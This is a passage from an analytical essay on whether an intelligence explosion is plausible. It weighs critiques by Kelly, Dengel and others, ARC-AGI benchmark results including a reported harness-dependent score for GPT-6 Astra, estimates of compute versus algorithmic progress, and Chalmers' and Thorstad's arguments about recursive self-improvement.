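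He is right that intelligence has no natural unit, so a claim that AI has become "twice as smart" has no clear meaning. But one mind can be better than another at everything. If one mind does better on sixty of a hundred tasks and the other on forty, there may be no fact about which is smarter, but if one does better on all hundred, we can rank them without a single scale of intelligence.

To rule out the second result, Kelly needs a further claim from engineering, that a design can't be the best at everything because improving one feature makes another worse. This is true when the competing designs have the same resources and technology. With more resources or better technology, a compromise can beat older specialised designs. A modern smartphone is a compromise between a camera, a music player and a computer, yet it does each job better than a consumer device built for that job in 1995.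 The brain runs on about 20 watts, and AI developers don't have to work within that limit.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also requires only that a machine be better than people at designing machines, not at everything. A program that had no sense of humour and could not find acorns could still be better than people at AI research. Kelly's trade-offs would prevent this only if AI research needs so many different abilities that a machine missing one of them would fail. That is possible, since researchers must choose problems, notice odd results and decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. We can find out only by measuring how well AI systems do this work.

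Kelly also asked why human intelligence could not already be the maximum. But by his own account, calculators and search engines exceed us in particular dimensions, so people are not at the limit in those dimensions.

Kelly's case is stronger against the idea that intelligence is growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that each new level of intelligence takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady rate. Kelly noted that this is nearly the opposite of an explosion, and such steady gains do not support Good's argument for one.

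Kelly's last criticism was of "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the biologist is, and physicists can't learn what a particle collider would reveal without building one. The need for experiments limits how quickly a superhuman AI could advance medicine or physics. It limits AI research less directly because most AI experiments run on computers, though they still need computing power.

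### What present systems lack

Critics in 2026 have named more specific gaps. Andreas Dengel, a managing director at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, replied to Sam Altman's statement that we are now in the singularity. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Dengel argues that present systems lack continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world, causal thinking and a way to integrate experience permanently. He considers these gaps, rather than computing power or model size, the main difficulty. He regards the singularity as a long-term possibility, because people still develop better systems and then use them to help create the next generation.

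Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney also argued in 2026 that current AI is organised in the wrong way. They object that a model's weights stay fixed after training, that it has no body, and that intelligence does not lie on a single scale. The last point is Kelly's, and the same replies apply.

A person who spends six months on a project becomes better at the next one. A model with fixed weights can carry lessons forward only if somebody stores them as text and feeds them back to it, or if its developers retrain it. It should therefore struggle with work that depends on long experience in one place.

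This is a serious handicap for an individual system, but it doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion. In Good's process, machines design better successors, so the first machine doesn't have to learn anything. A model with fixed weights could take part if it can do the design work within its memory. If good research depends on months of accumulated judgement that notes can't capture, fixed weights would limit what the model could contribute.

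Lacking a body should also cause AI trouble mainly outside AI research, in work such as nursing or plumbing. It's harder to draw predictions from Dengel's other two gaps, understanding the world and causal thinking, because he proposes no test for either. Causal thinking means knowing what would happen if you intervened, as well as which things usually occur together. Researchers can test it in artificial worlds where a player has to discover what each action does.

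A more radical group of critics holds that no program can think, and most of their arguments concern consciousness or understanding, not what a program can do. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, by the computer scientist Mark Bishop, collects three of them. In the first, "Dancing with Pixies", Bishop argues that if running the right program were enough to produce conscious experience, a cup of tea would be conscious too, because we can match the sequence of its physical states to the steps of any particular run of the program. The second is Searle's argument about understanding. The third, Penrose's, is the only one directly about an ability. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove, and Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that the statement is true. Even if he is right, designing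 better AI may never require that kind of insight. Bishop grants that computers will keep improving at many tasks, but he concludes that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. The first two arguments don't support that conclusion, because a program with no inner experience could still outperform the pair.

### Testing the definition with ARC-AGI

Chollet's definition predicts failure on easy but unfamiliar tasks, and he created a set of puzzles to test for it. Each puzzle in the 2019 version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic notions such as objects and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

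Enlarging language models was not enough to do well on these puzzles, as Chollet predicted, but the models improved when researchers changed the method. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then grew much larger, but those that answer without a separate reasoning stage still did poorly in March 2026. In the 2024 competition, by contrast, a team reached 53.5% by training its model further on the examples included in the test puzzles. OpenAI's o1 and o3 improved by working through each problem at length before answering.

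The second version, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules more complicated. A typical puzzle took people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two had solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. The designers treat anything below 5% on the second version as noise. A team from Nvidia won that year's competition with 24%, using a small model and large numbers of artificial puzzles.

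Large commercial models also improved on the second version, but the foundation suspects that some had trained on similar puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. Developers can generate millions of such puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. The puzzles then measure skill in Chollet's sense, because the system has had a lot of relevant practice.

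Accuracy also doesn't measure the resources a system uses to reach it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and makes one move at a time. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

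About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, which is the median number of moves among those who completed each level. The designers say humans can solve all the games, whereas the best AI systems scored below 1% at release. An average person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because each level's median excludes people who failed it. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester scored 48%.

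The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only moves, not a model's training or the calculation it does between moves. The test therefore measures how efficiently a system uses its experience of a new game, which is one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.4% and 7.8% on these games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the poor results to the harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls. ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

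OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then made a similar comparison itself.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's new model on two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. It supplies better memory but doesn't change the model's weights. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

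| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two scores in the headlines, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large or larger at every setting. With the better memory, turning reasoning off lowered the model's score by only about three points. There should be little private reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so keeping a fuller history of the game probably explains most of the gain at that setting.

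Critics can cite this as proof that organisation matters. The same Astra weights scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in another, so the higher score belongs to the whole system. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and corrects a comparison that TNW had itself repeated. Many reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol was tested in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

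People who expect rapid progress can cite the same table. The missing organisation was two memory features that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the test cost less with them at every setting. At maximum effort, it cost $17,332 instead of $26,098. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and closed to rival developers, but TNW points out that any developer can call the features it uses. Other companies' models can improve in a similar way. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came from a better model, without the adapter.

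The result supports the critics' claim that intelligence depends on organisation, but weakens any forecast that assumes the missing organisation will take decades to supply, since for these games it took a few months. The adapter doesn't fill the gap that Dengel described, because it helps the model remember what happened during a game but leaves its weights unchanged.

Astra's play is also evidence about causal thinking, at least in small worlds. It devised a shorthand for the game and used it to note where objects were, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than machines even after machines could finish the games.

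It is uncertain how far this extends beyond the games. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of human-level AI, warns that a test built on Chollet's definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Astra's other results give this worry some support. TNW reports that it scored 61 at launch on the Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. The model it replaced had the same score and did better on banking support and scientific programming. Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of the index the next day, so the tie may partly reflect an ageing test. Still, an eightfold gain on one benchmark with no gain on a broad index is what we would expect if intelligence has many dimensions, as Kelly argues.

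### Chollet's view in 2026

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the model that brought artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with the full range of human abilities. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, disagreed. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

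Chollet's own explanation of the early scores looks less convincing now. In his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, "has plateaued on true generalization". When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, he told an interviewer for Fast Company Middle East that models failed because they depended on memorisation and retrieval and had never seen such games. "A human is never lost," he said. Six months later, Astra was rarely lost in these games either. He could answer that OpenAI had trained it on many similar games, as the foundation suspected with the earlier puzzles. ARC Prize's report on Astra does not investigate this. He could also say that the progress came from better reasoning methods, which would be consistent with his remark about pretraining.

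The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 made a narrower claim that the new scores do not refute. It said AI reasoning can automate work where the model already has enough knowledge of the subject and can get exact feedback on whether its answers are correct, but that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained well out of reach. Some AI research tasks give that kind of feedback, such as making a training program run faster, but others do not, such as deciding which problem is worth a year's work. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test those decisions because every game has a fixed goal. ARC Prize says it is now exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

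## How much AI progress came from computing power and how much from better methods

Astra's scores on the two harnesses came from the same weights, so extra training can't explain the difference. Most AI progress is harder to attribute, because developers bought more computing power, improved their algorithms and collected better data in the same years. How much came from each matters to the singularity dispute because progress that depends on buying more chips will slow when money runs short, while progress that depends on better methods might speed up if AI systems could invent them.

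### The bitter lesson

The best-known case for computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He saw the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but the improvement levels off. A method that relies on more computing power then overtakes it.

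In chess, Deep Blue's deep search outperformed programs that encoded human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models that did much more calculation beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from examples have replaced early programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes.

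Sutton thought that researchers kept making the mistake of writing their own discoveries into programs because they planned as though their computers would never improve. But computing becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical project. He concluded that researchers should instead build only general methods, chiefly search and learning, that can make discoveries themselves.

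Sutton wasn't equating computing power with intelligence. He was recommending one kind of organisation, the kind that can turn extra computing power into knowledge.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional network, a design for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought a network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computing. People also choose the architecture, prepare the data and plan the training. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore all this work.

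Brooks and Sutton disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Sutton lists convolution among the few ideas built into modern vision systems, and Brooks doesn't claim that the old hand-built programs were better. Brooks's example also suggests measuring a design's value by how much computing power it saves.

Brooks was less successful as a forecaster. He expected the slowing of Moore's law to make Sutton's approach impractical, citing computer architects who said the doubling time for a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. That is a factor of 1.3 million over ten years, of which they attribute a factor of only 32 to Moore's law. Developers must have got most of the growth in other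 ways, such as buying more chips, using specialised ones and training for longer. This supports Brooks's complaint that only very large companies could afford the approach. It also means past growth in training compute depended heavily on rising budgets, which can't multiply indefinitely.

### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers have tried to measure exactly what extra computing power buys. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their errors:

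L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next, and then the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these numbers.
- N is the number of parameters, another name for weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
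- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α describe how much loss a limited number of parameters adds, and how quickly that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β do the same for a limited amount of data.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives its loss, and that of a model with ten times as much of each, as follows:

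Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times the parameters and data: 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the larger model needs about 100 times as much training compute, or 5.9 × 10^25 operations instead of 5.9 × 10^23. This increase halves the part of the loss above the floor E. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.06.

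Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) have since corrected these numbers in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the results from a graph and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the printed values too heavily, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best ones. Justifying their narrow uncertainty ranges would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these, the loss in the example is 1.89 instead of 1.97.

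The correction did not change the practical advice that developers with a fixed training budget should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did. The faulty fit had implied about 70. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-token ratio only minimises the loss for a given training budget. Developers now often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained.

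### Does a small fall in loss matter?

A fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 is larger than it sounds. It raises the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token from about 14% to about 16%, and by the same formula even a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%.

How much more capable a lower loss makes a model depends on which tokens the model predicts better. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a problem stated earlier in the text. If the model's probability for each of those answers rises from 10% to 90%, it goes from failing at the problems to solving nearly all of them, but the average loss falls by only about 0.02. Slightly better guesses at surnames and dates could lower the loss by the same amount without improving the model's reasoning.

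For Chinchilla, a small difference in predicted loss did matter. The original formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla's predicted loss is only about 0.06 lower before rounding, yet it scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

The two models had the same training budget, but Chinchilla did better because Hoffmann and colleagues had found a better way to divide it between model size and data. Based on their 2020 scaling law, Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the switch was worth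 as much as 1.75 times the training compute for models on the scale of GPT-2, and 4 times for those on the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

People usually cite scaling laws as evidence that increasing size makes AI more capable. This scaling law was also an improvement in method, and researchers used computing power to run the hundreds of experiments that led to it.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

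Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of performance. If it triples every year, a result that takes 9 × 10^23 operations today will take 10^23 in two years.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports how much better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train image-recognition programs. The amount needed to match AlexNet, a well-known program from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 per year. The paper also notes that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, and that neither is negligible.

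Estimates for language models are higher and vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers 2012 to 2023 and gives a factor of about 3 per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many benchmarks on a single scale, and its main method gives about 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and gives 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method.

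If training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, we can use these estimates to work out how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods. The two growth factors multiply, so each one's share of the total growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of both logarithms.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share from training compute | Share from better methods and data |
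|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 56% | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 44% | 56% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 34% | 66% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 26% | 74% |

The split between computing power and better methods is rough, because the estimates cover different years and each is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the lowest estimate. MIRI expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

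The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate includes post-training, when developers later train the model to follow instructions and to reason. Both MIRI and Ho et al. also rely on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by preparing a model for the tests.

MIRI measures how little computing power developers need to match an ability that some model already has. Catching up is easier than getting ahead, because a small model can learn from a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A catch-up rate of 60 therefore doesn't mean that the best models improve as though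 their developers had 60 times the computing power.

There is also very little data. MIRI fits a line through the models that used the least training compute at each level of ability, and that line may rest on only a few points. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that improvement repeated every month, methods would become 5^12, or about 244 million, times more efficient in a year. Statistical models fitted to many systems avoid such absurd results, but they need extra assumptions. One is that every company's methods are equally good at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of growth as much as nine times slower.

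Comparing pairs of similar models gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates from this a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The Epoch AI article also gives a guess of about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. I would put more weight on "several times a year" than on any one of these numbers.

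### Better data, and methods that need scale

Even an estimate that methods become several times more efficient each year is hard to reconcile with the algorithms themselves. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different.

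Better data may explain much of the gap. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all the progress that computing power doesn't explain. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add text written by other models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published in September 2026, compares old and new training recipes on old and new data. The 2019 data set held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 data set draws on the whole internet, using a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model. The newer data accounted for most of the gain, though the article warns against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered.

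*Algorithmic progress in language models* put the efficiency gain from better methods at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues offer a different explanation for that figure, that some methods save far more computing power in large models than in small ones. They removed a small model's modern improvements one at a time and found that most were worth less than a doubling of training compute. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design for processing text, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100 times.

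They then trained models of increasing size and found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the LSTM as the models grew. It was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and training data by 3.7, and the other improvements by 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the Transformer and the rebalancing account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

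If this is right, two ideas produced most of the measured progress, and developers benefited from them by enlarging their models every year. The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues tested a modern Transformer that uses only some of its weights for each token. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as computing budgets rise, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

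The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extend to about 100,000 times the computing power used in the tests. A small error in the measured trend would greatly change the result. The work also leaves out post-training and has no experiments on data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and uses two simple formulas to explain its importance. Let M be the quality of the methods and T the training compute. Forecasters usually assume:

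capability = M × T

In an extreme case of methods that need scale, the formula would instead be:

capability = (the smaller of M and T) × T

If M and T are both 10, each formula gives 100. Suppose research raises M to 1,000 while T stays at 10. The usual formula gives 10,000, but the other still gives 100, because the developers lack the computing power to use the new methods.

The paper also suggests a less restrictive reading. Developers expected computing power to keep growing, so they may have looked for methods that suit large models and neglected ones that would help at a fixed size. In that case, past progress is weak evidence of what they could find if computing power stopped growing.

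### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

In 2025, OpenAI's models went against the usual trend of using more computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each main GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5's final training run probably used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. GPT-5 still did better than this immediate predecessor at many useful tasks, including coding.

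Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. In 2024, they found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made a small amount of post-training much more valuable. In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 took about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance.

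GPT-4.5's results suggest that scaling still works, although some commentators took GPT-5 as a sign that it had stopped. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 models to project how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly exceeded the projection. Extra pretraining still helped, but OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models.

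GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than its predecessor's, but developing the model probably took more in total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that better methods can replace computing power, since OpenAI probably needed a lot of computing power to find those methods.

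The saving was also likely to be temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would equal that budget after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. For this reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

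### Computing power spent while answering

Reasoning models such as o1 and o3 also use more computing power for each answer, because they write out their reasoning first. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. Comparing training compute alone makes these models look more efficient than they are, because it leaves out the extra computing they do for each answer.

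This extra computing power helps only with the right training. An older model that writes for longer mostly produces more text, while a reasoning model has learned to check its steps and try another approach when one fails. This checking and retrying is a form of the search that Sutton recommended, but as Brooks would point out, people had to work out how to train models to do it.

Better methods also reduce the computing power a model needs to answer questions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year, not counting better hardware. The estimate is based on the prices of a small number of openly available models over a short period, so changes in profit margins could distort it.

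### What AI researchers expected in 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a panel report, AAAI (2025), with a survey of 475 people. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses the panel saw in current systems, including in long-term planning, continuous learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning.

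The survey is evidence of what researchers believed. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the respondents were academics, who rarely have the computing power to train the largest models. Company researchers do, but their employers profit from confidence in scaling.

The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. If it means pretraining ever larger models, leading developers soon changed course. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports the OpenAI co-founder's view that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and would be followed by a new age of research. If the term covers any neural network trained with a lot of computing power, it includes reasoning models, and the majority's prediction is still unresolved.

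Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that memory and causal reasoning, two of the weaknesses on the panel's list, have since improved, but the results don't show continuous learning.

### Is "organisation or scale" a real choice?

Training a model uses computing power to find organisation that nobody knows how to write by hand, so computing power and organisation are only partly separate explanations for what the model can do.

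We also can't always divide the credit between computing power and methods. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a modern Transformer was about 8 to 29 times as efficient as an LSTM, but they estimate that at 2023 computing budgets, switching from an LSTM to even an early Transformer increased efficiency by a factor of 352. The larger gain required both the new design and the computing power, so the percentages in the table above are meaningful only if the value of a method doesn't depend on scale.

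Training can find only what a model's design allows. For example, if a model's weights are fixed after training, a longer training run won't let it keep learning afterwards. Critics who say that larger versions of present systems will lack something essential may therefore be right about a particular design. But to argue against a near singularity, they also have to explain why developers won't change the design, as they did when they adopted Transformers and reasoning training.

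The evidence is mixed on how much methods could improve without more training compute. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that progress would slow, but they cover only innovations up to 2023. Epoch AI observes that models later improved for a year with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If AI systems could produce that data themselves, a limit on training compute would hold them back less than the history of the Transformer suggests.

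## Whether gains in AI capability would compound

If AI systems learned to improve training methods and produce their own data, each gain might help produce the next, or the gains might shrink until they hardly mattered. Chalmers identified the premise that Good's argument needs to rule out shrinking gains, and economists have turned a similar premise into a condition that researchers can try to measure.

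### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" exceeds the most intelligent person by about as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues from three premises:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

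He concludes that there will be AI++. The timetable is loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. He replies to Penrose that if the brain relies on physical processes that no ordinary program can copy, engineers might build machines that use the same processes. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring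 intelligence through behaviour alone.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Developers can do this with machine learning by improving the learning algorithm or training for longer. Parents create human-level intelligence, but they can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Making a brain simulation more exact only brings it closer to the original brain. Chalmers expects that people will either build the first AI by an extendible method or find one soon afterwards.

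The third premise rests on Good's argument that each machine could design a better one. The argument works only if an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, but if the gains start at 10% and halve each time, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

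The proportionality thesis has to hold for only a limited number of generations. Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability, not just intelligence, if increasing that ability brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming is one example. He therefore doesn't need the single scale of intelligence that Kelly rejects. But an explosion in programming ability would transform medicine or politics only if other abilities rose with it, and Chalmers considers it an open question whether they would.

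Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms are correct. An intelligence explosion would require the thesis to hold many times in a row, and the Turing example shows only that it can hold once.

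### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes only how fast they would improve after that, so his argument doesn't depend on the claim that computing power is not intelligence.

Thorstad first objects that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. He also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The complexity brake is the same objection applied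 to the study of intelligence. Thorstad argues that machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself.

The best reply is compatible with all of this. Moore's law continued for decades while the productivity of chip research fell sharply, because the industry kept increasing its effort. In an intelligence explosion, research effort would increase because the AI itself improved. Whether progress then sped up would depend on whether effort grew faster than the difficulty of research, and the fishing comparison doesn't show whether it would.

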